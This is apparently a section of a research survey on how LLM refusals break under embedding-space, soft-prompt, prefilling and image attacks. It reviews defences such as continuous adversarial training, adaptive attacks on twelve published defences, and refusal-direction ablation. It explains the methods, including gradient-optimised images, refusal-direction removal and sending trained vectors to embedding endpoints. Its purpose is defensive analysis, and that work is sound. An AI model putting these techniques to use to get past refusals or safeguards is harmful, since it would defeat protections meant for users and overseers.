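A simplified example shows what training on embedding attacks within a radius can achieve. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score s is above zero, and moving the embeddings a distance d in the worst direction lowers s by k × d. With s = 1 and k = 20, a move of 0.05 stops the refusal. If training raises s to 2 and lowers k to 10, the attacker has to move the embeddings by 0.2.

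A text prompt can use only the vocabulary's fixed embeddings, which limits how far a prompt of a given length can push the score. The model stops refusing when the score passes a threshold, and training may raise that threshold beyond what text can reach. An attacker who inserts vectors directly can still push the score further until the model stops refusing.

Real models are not linear, and a text suffix adds new tokens instead of slightly moving the old ones, so only experiments can show whether training on embedding attacks protects against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that resistance to continuous attacks correlated almost perfectly with resistance to GCG across four versions of a Gemma model. They also ran an attack with no limit on its radius, which reached its target on every model, including the adversarially trained ones, although those models resisted attacks within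 the radius better.

An added soft prompt can be very different from the perturbations used in CAT. CAT changes only the embeddings of the request's own tokens, by a few per cent of their length, whereas learned vectors such as DefensiveTokens can be far larger than ordinary token embeddings. CAT may have a better chance against the attack by Li and colleagues, which also makes small changes to the request's own embeddings.

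### A proof for linear transformers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical account of why perturbing embeddings helps against attacks on the input. They study a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N numerical examples and a query, and it has to predict the query's value. During training, an adversary moves the examples' embeddings by up to ε. At test time, another adversary moves the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. With C and C′ as constants, the model's expected squared error under this second attack is at most:

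C × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

With two singular values of 1, N = 10, M = 5 and an attacker's radius of ρ = 2, the first term of the bound, ignoring constants, is 2.4 without adversarial training and 0.14 with a training radius of ε = 2. If ρ grows to 100 while ε stays at 2, the term rises to 59. A larger training radius lowers the bound, but for any fixed training radius the bound grows without limit as the attacker's radius grows.

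The proof is weaker evidence about usefulness. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction, ε² appears inside a matrix inverse, so with a fixed embedding matrix the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero cannot be manipulated, but it is as useless as a chat model that refuses everything. The result is an upper bound for a simplified training objective on linear regression, so it makes the transfer to chat models plausible but does not prove it.

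### A regulariser for the embedding matrix

The bound is smaller when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang's ER-CAT therefore adds a penalty to CAT's loss, equal to the sum of (σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is the average singular value. The table shows GCG's success rate on 100 requests, averaged over five tries, and the win rate on AlpacaEval. Each cell lists the values for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

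| Model | GCG success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

The loss of usefulness is much larger than knowledge tests would suggest. CAT made Mistral very hard to jailbreak with GCG but cut its win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%. ER-CAT gave Vicuna much better answers than CAT did, but PAIR's success rate on that model rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT lowered the win rate by another 16 points for little gain in safety. ER-CAT took 9% to 36% longer to train than CAT, which still meant under 20 minutes for the larger models.

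It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself preserve more usefulness. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made little consistent difference, and their comparison doesn't include zero.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

CAT averages its loss over all training examples, so a few requests on which the model remains vulnerable may contribute little to it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, which gives such examples more weight. WARDEN replaces the average of the losses L with τ × log(average of exp(L/τ)), plus a term that helps set τ. In the resulting gradient, each example's weight is proportional to exp(L/τ). If two examples have losses of 1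 and 3, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73 with τ = 2, but 0.48 and 0.52 with τ = 20.

The best version recalculates τ at every training step. The table shows its average attack success rate across plain requests, written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG on 40 HarmBench requests, first without WARDEN and then with it. The last column uses the harmless commands from Xhonneux and colleagues.

| Model and base method | Average attack success | Harmless commands answered |
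|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

On Zephyr, the safer model refused more than half of the harmless commands. Mistral with CAPO improved about as much without refusing so many. WARDEN needed about as much computation as the base methods, since it only changes how the software combines losses it has already calculated.

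The undefended Llama models scored 11.3% and 5.0% in the same tests, so CAT alone gave them almost no extra protection. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 42.5% to 5%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested a released CAT version of that model, GCG succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 32.5% without a defence.

Adding text attacks to the training may make it more reliable. *MixAT* (2025) argues that training only on continuous perturbations, or only on a limited set of text attacks, generalises poorly, so it combines the two. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a released MixAT version of Zephyr had an average attack success rate of 1.3% and still answered 97.5% of the harmless commands. Adding WARDEN reduced the success rate to zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples can't guarantee protection against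 attacks very different from those in training.

### Cheaper training with low-rank changes

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) make latent adversarial training more efficient. They keep the model's weights fixed and train a small correction that can change the activations along only a few directions. They also generate the perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, which leaves out the quarter of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the attack.

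On average, the method needs 29.6% less computation per step than full latent adversarial training and trains only 0.0118% as many parameters as the model has, but it protects less well. When Llama 3.1 8B was used to classify film reviews, GCG succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 2% after full latent adversarial training, 8% after CAT and 15% with this method. The experiments cover only classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would preserve refusals or good answers in a chat model.

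The correction has to cover enough of the input. On a smaller model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction acted only on the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20. He, Lin and colleagues prove that a correction at one position can fail because, in the next layer, attention carries the attack's effect to that position from earlier ones. This limitation is worth checking for in any defence that acts at a single position, although SafeToken differs because it is part of the input to every layer.

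### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Adaptive text attacks can also defeat defences without access to the embedding layer. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that propose a prompt, measure how well it works and use the result to improve the next attempt. Depending on the defence, they used gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic search guided by a language model. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

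| Defence | Approach | Automated attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Written prompts | Over 95% |
| RPO | Optimised text prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit breakers, StruQ | Fine-tuning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test instruction | Bypassed in every case |
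| MELON | Second run with a hidden instruction | 76–95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Many of the same defences had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Meta SecAlign, for instance, had let through only 2% of them on AgentDojo. The 100% rate for circuit breakers came from text prompts on HarmBench, so people who can't change input vectors can also exploit the weakness that the embedding attack had exposed.

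Of the 12 defences, RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) is the closest to a safety prefix. Its developers used gradients to find a text prompt that prevents harmful replies, training it on earlier and newly generated attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with RPO and without it. This finding and the adaptive test of DefensiveTokens make safety prefixes' results against fixed attacks less reassuring. But a soft prompt can express more than a text prompt, so RPO's failure doesn't prove that safety prefixes would fail equally badly.

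Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so the results show that these defences can fail but not how much computing power an ordinary attacker would need. Automated attacks also missed some weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them.

None of the 12 defences is continuous adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues argue that, in image recognition, only training that optimises new perturbations throughout has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. CAT does optimise new perturbations throughout, but it trains on embedding attacks rather than text prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues tested one published adaptive text attack, which succeeded on every request to the original Phi-3-mini and on none after CAT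 or CAPO. They did not tailor the attack to the trained models, so an attacker who did might do better.

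## What measurements inside the model say about fragile refusals

A few learned vectors can switch refusals on or off, so whatever produces refusals must be easy to influence from the input. Early studies traced refusal to one direction in models' activations and to the first few tokens of the reply. Later work has complicated both findings.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the average activations at positions just after the instruction:

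r = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. They kept the candidate that controlled refusals best on separate instructions while changing other behaviour least.

The researchers then removed this direction to test whether refusals depend on it. If u is r scaled to length 1, the part of an activation x that lies along u is (u·x)u, and subtracting it leaves x′ = x − (u·x)u. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 4), then u·x is 4.4 and x′ is (−0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to u. When they did this at every layer and position, refusal rates on 100 harmful requests fell sharply. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

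The removal left most other abilities intact. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of mathematical word problems. Scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently, by 2.3 points for this model. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

Removing the direction didn't always end refusals. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Llama 2 therefore seems to have some way of refusing that doesn't depend on this direction. Qwen 7B, whose system prompt is minimal, gave harmful replies to between 74% and 80% of requests with or without the prompt.

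Arditi and colleagues also examined how a text jailbreak affects the refusal direction. On a small Qwen model, an optimised suffix lowered the activations' similarity to this direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. A soft prompt could work the same way, since its added vectors also take attention away from the request. But this evidence comes from one model and one suffix, which consisted of real tokens rather than learned vectors.

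### Several directions instead of one

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. Their method resembles prompt tuning, but the trained vector acts on the model's inner activations. They trained the vector to cause refusals of harmless requests when added, stop refusals of harmful ones when removed, and otherwise leave harmless answers unchanged. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores, but the drop was about 40% smaller than when removing directions found by averaging.

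Wollschläger and colleagues also found regions of directions that control refusal. In the simplest case, two perpendicular directions b₁ and b₂ form the edges of a cone, and every mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ with non-negative λ also controls refusal. Even when two directions are perpendicular, removing one in an early layer can change how strongly later layers express the other. When they searched for directions that stay unaffected by each other's removal, they still found several.

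*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all the kinds share, while other features shape the style of each. A shared core would explain why one short soft prompt can affect refusals on many topics.

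Models also seem to depend on a particular direction because of how they are trained. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removed the refusal direction at random during safety training, and the models learned to refuse without it.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their method can't distinguish between these, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead computes the direction from refused and answered prompts.

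In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal inside the model. According to *Minionese* (2026), a later study of multilingual safety, they read harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. When they steered along the refusal direction instead, models tended to refuse without reversing their judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues add in their summary that a model may refuse an instruction it internally classes as harmless, which could account for some over-refusal.

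If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak could suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. The evidence on whether jailbreaks do this is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B, but the jailbreaks that lowered it most weren't the most successful. The researchers checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but adding a refusal direction would also cause them.

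*HARC* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on the jailbreak. While the model read the prompt, three attacks had three different effects:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting by another model | Below zero | Active |
| CodeAttack, a request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again during the reply, but by then the model was already complying. The PAIR result also shows that an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. The same measurement on a soft prompt would show whether the prompt hides the harm, suppresses the refusal or does both.

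### Safety training that mostly changes the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes how a reply begins. They compared chat models with their base versions on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the same change reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that an explanation usually follows an apology, so training could make it appear safe just by making the apology likely.

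To see whether real training does this, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, to measure how far the chat model's next-token probabilities p differ from the base model's q at each position of a harmful reply. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, and the chat model gives 95% to "I" and 5% to "Sure" while the base model gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.96. If the chat model later gives 88% to the next word of a harmful answer and the base model gives it 90%, the divergence is only 0.002. In the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

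Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't normally start with half of a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training on how to recover from one.

This explains why soft-prompt attacks can succeed by training only for an agreeable opening. The chat model differs most from its base version in the opening tokens, and it is less likely to refuse after them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that requiring a one-letter answer suppresses refusal, which also fits this account because the format leaves no room for an opening apology.

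Training can also affect later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, which made the models more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Averaged over three models, suppression at tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a staged version.

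### Signs of harm that persist during the reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still refuse once a harmful reply is under way. Supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10% for many models. Claude Sonnet 4 held up better, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with 100 tokens. Models trained to refuse partway through a reply also refused less often as the supplied text grew longer, and with 500 tokens they refused about 40% of the time.

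The activations still contained signs of harm, but these were easiest to read at particular tokens. Chat software marks the start of each assistant reply with a short header. The researchers inserted this header again in the middle of a reply and trained a linear classifier on the activations there. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Activations at the last ordinary token were much less informative.

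Immediately after the user's prompt, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues found the two kinds of request easy to separate, probably because they used plain questions, whereas this study's data included jailbreaks written to disguise harm.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses this information to decide whether to refuse. After several hundred tokens of harmful text, the harm is visible in the text, and separate moderation models also detected 91% to 99.6% of such cases. A second experiment gives better evidence because it uses no trained classifier. The researchers inserted the header and let the model continue for up to 20 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 again refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The model could still refuse at that point, but it rarely did during ordinary generation.

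The effect was weaker in less safety-trained models such as DeepSeek's, although the classifier worked almost perfectly on them. A model can therefore contain information about harm but rarely act on it. This resembles the drop in the refusal signal that Yang and colleagues measured in reasoning models. The tests covered supplied text, written jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but not embedding-space attacks, which could also optimise against the classifier.

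### A change of whitespace

The October 2026 experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* shows how much the opening of a reply can matter even without learned vectors. The full results for the base version of Olmo 3 7B cover 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, with eight replies to each.

| Opening | Refused unsafe requests | Refused safe requests | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
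|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

The last two openings contain the same word and comma, but the second made the model both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers compared the model's activations just after each opening with activations from training documents. For the opening with line breaks, all the nearest matches came from synthetic texts in which a model reasons through a problem, 83% of which begin with "Okay". When a space replaced the line breaks, only a quarter of the nearest matches came from these texts, and the model tended to answer directly, in about 140 tokens instead of 600.

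The opening apparently selects the type of document the model imitates, and in one type the writer considers a request before answering. Similarly, a prefix selected one of several trained tasks in the small transformers of Petrov and colleagues. The opening's effect varies by model, however. In two Qwen3 base models, the opening with line breaks reduced refusals of unsafe requests. The classifier counted as harmful some replies that had only begun to comply or had repeated the request, so 42.4% overstates the share of usable harmful answers.

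The experiment also suggests that chat training is not the only source of refusals. Olmo's base version already refused more than half of the unsafe requests, and its training data contained documents with standard refusal phrases.

### Two studies that change embeddings in opposite directions

Two studies from April 2026 seem to conflict on how robust refusals are. Both changed a request's embeddings so slightly that each vector's nearest token stayed the same. Li and colleagues did this to make models comply, while Saglam and Kalogerias did it to make replies safer.

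| | Li and colleagues | Saglam and Kalogerias |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful replies | Safe replies |
| Guidance for each change | The exact gradient | An estimate from the scores of a few replies |
| What the search measures | The probability of a chosen reply | The moderation score of the generated reply |
| Models | Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | gpt-oss 20B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 1B |

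Saglam and Kalogerias report, without giving numbers, that running their search in reverse failed to produce meaningfully harmful replies in earlier experiments. One reason they give is that moderation scores for refusals are already close to zero, so the differences between them are mostly noise. They also think that safety training surrounds each request with a broad region in which the model refuses, leaving only narrow regions of compliance that small random changes don't reach. They take the failure as indirect evidence that safety training protects against low-effort attacks.

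The first reason weakens the case for the second, because a search that receives no useful signal will fail whatever the shape of the region. Suppose that a small change to the embeddings raises the probability of a compliant reply from one in a million to one in 100,000. This is easy to detect with an exact gradient, because the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 2.3. But the moderation service scores only the replies that the model generates. With nine replies at the higher probability, the chance that any of them complies is less than 0.01%, so the scores would almost certainly not reflect the increase.

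The estimate would be poor even without this problem. A 20-token request has 81,920 adjustable numbers in a model that uses 4,096 per token. Even for a smooth score without noise, a gradient estimated from eight random nudges has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. A step of a given length therefore makes about 1% as much progress as it would along the true gradient.

Even so, the same crude estimates did make replies safer, and on Llama 3.1 the number of nudges hardly mattered. This suggests that safe replies are easier to reach than harmful ones, at least from the requests in the experiment. But the safety search starts from requests that have just produced a high-scoring reply, while the reverse search starts mostly from requests that the model firmly refuses.

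Other results are reasons not to conclude too much from the failed reversal. Li and colleagues found compliant inputs close to ordinary requests on all four of their models. Dubey and colleagues broke refusals on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the safety study, by repeatedly adding random noise to the embeddings. Their noise may have been larger, so their result doesn't strictly contradict the failed reversal. Still, the failed reversal is evidence only about weak searches, and an attacker who can alter embeddings usually has the weights and can compute exact gradients.

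A fair test would search one model towards harmful replies and towards safe ones, using exact gradients and then estimated gradients in each direction. All four searches would need the same limit on movement and the same judge. If estimated gradients failed in the harmful direction where exact ones succeeded, the search method would explain the result. If exact gradients also failed, the claim about safety training would be much stronger.

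Such a test should also report distances, because a vector can move substantially without its nearest token changing. For example, two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so a vector starting at one can move about 0.7 towards the other before its nearest token changes. Real embeddings can be closer together, but the gaps between them still leave a lot of room for movement.

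### Is refusal a thin layer over intact abilities?

One interpretation of these results is that refusal training leaves harmful abilities in place and adds a small mechanism that blocks them. The experiments of Arditi and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues support this, as does the fact that universal soft prompts work on unseen requests. The work on harmfulness signals suggests, more specifically, that models hold plenty of information about harm but that this information is only weakly connected to the reply.

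To test this interpretation, researchers would need to compare the content of the answers. They could take questions that a chat model normally refuses and ask them of that model under attack, the same model before refusal training, and a model trained without data on the topic. Experts would then grade the answers for accuracy. If refusal is a thin layer, the first two models should do equally well and the third much worse.

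Two studies include partial controls, but neither measures whether an attacked model's harmful answers are correct. Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal leaves general knowledge almost unchanged, but they tested this with questions the model wouldn't normally refuse. For unlearning, Chen, Xu and colleagues included a model that had never learned the facts, though the soft prompts themselves could store the answers.

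Staged preference training and training with the refusal direction removed both produced refusals that depend less on one direction or on the first few tokens. The finding that refusals are shallow therefore describes common training methods and doesn't set a limit on what training can achieve.

### Or does any behaviour yield to optimised inputs?

A second possibility is that refusal is no more fragile than anything else a model does. A single learned vector can make a model produce 150 random characters, so it isn't surprising that one can make it agree to a request it would otherwise refuse. An added direction or a short safety prefix can also easily make a model refuse more often.

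The right control would train soft prompts to suppress a behaviour unrelated to safety, such as replying in the user's language. These prompts would need the same length, training and limits on how far they can move as those used to attack refusals. The behaviour would also need to be as consistent as refusal before the attack. If both behaviours broke down equally fast, the result would be evidence about learned inputs in general.

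The closest evidence comes from the other experiments in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, which use text openings instead of soft prompts. A two-token opening raised Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. As with refusal training, the trained model's probabilities differed from the base model's mostly at the first two tokens. The researchers also created such an opening by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data. An opening with "Chicken" then raised accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the same opening without the replacement.

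The first few tokens can therefore control reasoning as well as refusal. But these openings bring out an ability, while an attack on refusals has to overcome a behaviour that developers trained the model to keep. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect on reasoning varies between models.

### Or do the vectors lie too far from ordinary text?

The third interpretation is that soft prompts put a model in a state that no text would produce. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for input vectors that match no token, so a failure on such inputs might be only weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. This applies even to the small changes in the April studies, since an altered vector is still not a row of the embedding table.

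A suitable control would run a text attack on the same models and requests, with comparable computation, and check whether it affects the activations in the same way. The comparison by Li and colleagues covers part of this. The two text attacks they tested usually produced fewer harmful replies than their own method, so some of the weakness that embedding attacks expose is hard to exploit with text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that resistance to text attacks and resistance to embedding attacks rose and fell together across four versions of one model, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit related weaknesses.

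Ordinary text can also produce the failures seen in the internal measurements. A text suffix suppressed the refusal direction, 25 tokens of supplied text ended most refusals, and changing the whitespace altered the rate of harmful replies about 200-fold. The inputs in an embedding attack are far from ordinary text, which is a good reason not to apply the attack's success rate to people using a chat window, but that distance doesn't explain why refusals are fragile.

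## Open-weight models, serving software and who can reach the embedding layer

What someone can do with a soft prompt depends on how they reach the model. Most people type text into a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers while the weights stay private. Many services also accept images or sound, and some servers accept embeddings directly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the whole computation.

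### Four levels of access

| Access | What the person controls | Attacking with learned vectors | A safety prefix added by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of the request | Not possible directly | Stays in place |
| Images or audio | Pixels or sound, which the model converts into vectors | Possible within limits, usually by optimising on another model | Stays in place |
| An endpoint that accepts embeddings | Some or all of the input vectors | Possible, if the attacker can train the vectors elsewhere | Depends on the operator's software |
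| Downloaded weights | Everything | Possible, including the training | The holder can leave it out |

A user who can only type would first have to turn a soft prompt into words, and nearest-token projection discards most of what each vector contains. Other conversions sometimes work, as when Yang, Zeng and colleagues turned their defence against prompt leaking into real tokens, but the result is a text prompt and has the same limits as any other.

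### Images as a restricted soft prompt

A model that accepts images usually passes them through an encoder, a separate network that represents the picture as vectors. A projection then fits these vectors to the language model's embedding space, and they enter the model alongside the text. Write I for the image's pixels and g(I) for the vectors they produce. An attacker with the weights can solve:

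minimise over I: −log p(y | [g(I); E(x)])

This is the prompt-tuning objective with g(I) in place of the free matrix P. The attacker backpropagates the error through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. The attacker can use only vectors that some image produces, so the best image can't have a lower loss than the best soft prompt of the same length. Gemma 4 also projects audio into its embedding space, so the same reasoning applies to sound.

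Early open models had almost no resistance to this. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) optimised images against four of them and got the toxic phrase they wanted every time. They counted a reply as toxic if it contained the target words, so the 100% success rate shows control over a short output but is little evidence about longer harmful answers. When an attacked model did give advice on a crime, they judged the advice poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability.

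Text attacks of the time were much weaker. Carlini and colleagues built test cases for GPT-2 that they knew had a successful attack text. The better of two search methods solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. They concluded that a failed text attack was not evidence that a model was robust, and conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, as GCG did when it appeared the same year.

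### Do image attacks transfer to hosted models?

An attacker can't compute gradients for a hosted model, so they have to optimise an image on an open model and hope it also works on the hosted one. GCG's text suffixes transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard in 2023, but images transferred much less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 open models and found that universal image jailbreaks rarely transferred. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from the same initial weights and differed only in some later training.

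Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, using a single image optimised on a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it on three small hosted models and excluded the most harmful requests.

| Hosted model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
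| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

These gains are modest. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model, so any one model's rise could be due to chance, although all three rose. The attack also changes the wording of the request. On AdvBench requests to four open models not used in the optimisation, the new wording alone succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the wording and image together. Cui and colleagues don't separate the two effects for the hosted models.

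The image transferred because the researchers optimised it under random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Without these restrictions, the attack succeeded on 63.3% of AdvBench requests to the model used for the optimisation but only 2.3% of those to a newer model from the same family. With them, the rates were 72.7% and 35.8%. The restricted image developed patterns that looked like letters. An image seems to transfer better when it is less like an unrestricted soft prompt and more like something many models have learned to recognise.

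Images with ordinary readable content can work nearly as well as optimised ones. In the same experiments, a method that writes part of the harmful request into the picture averaged 66.5% on one set of requests to open models, compared with 71.1% for the optimised image, though it needs a new picture for every request. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) collected 47,524 attacks made on open models and replayed them on six hosted ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly half of the attacks came from two methods that put text or flowcharts in the image. When one of these attacks succeeds on a hosted model, the model has misjudged content it can read, so the result is not evidence about learned vectors.

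Altered pixels are much better at making hosted models misdescribe a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make small changes to an image so that openly available encoders represent it like a different image. Ten hosted models that were sent the altered images described the attacker's chosen scene 77.1% of the time on average. The rates were 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same encoders. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably stop the attack and sometimes made it work better. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) showed similar errors by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages.

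Attacks that make a model misdescribe an image transfer better than attacks that break its refusals, probably because of where each attack acts. Nie and colleagues measured strong similarities in how different encoders represent images, so a change that fools several open encoders has a good chance of fooling a hidden one. Breaking a refusal also depends on how a particular language model responds to the encoder's vectors, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* identifies this connection between encoder and language model as critical to transfer. Misdescription is still a safety problem, since Nie and colleagues used it to get unsafe images past content moderation, but it doesn't show that a hosted model will answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

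### Servers that accept embeddings

Some server software lets a client send embeddings instead of text. One example is vLLM, an open-source program that many organisations use to run language models. An operator has to switch the option on, and vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* advises doing so only for trusted users, because input of the wrong shape may crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* and AWS Neuron's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describe the same feature for other products built on vLLM.

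The feature has ordinary uses, such as accepting embeddings that another system has already produced or reusing stored embeddings for prompts that recur. NVIDIA also presents it as a way to protect privacy, since the server never receives the original text. That protection is weak if the client sends unmodified embeddings from an open-weight model, because each vector is then an exact row of a public table and anyone who intercepts the request can look up the words. To hide the words, the client would have to transform the vectors before sending them.

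An endpoint of this kind returns generated text but no gradients. If the server runs an open-weight model, an attacker can train a soft prompt on a downloaded copy and send the finished vectors. If the operator has fine-tuned the model privately, the vectors may work less well. If nobody outside has the model's weights, the attacker would need to estimate gradients from its replies. When Saglam and Kalogerias did this, their estimates were very rough, and their reversed search failed to produce harmful answers.

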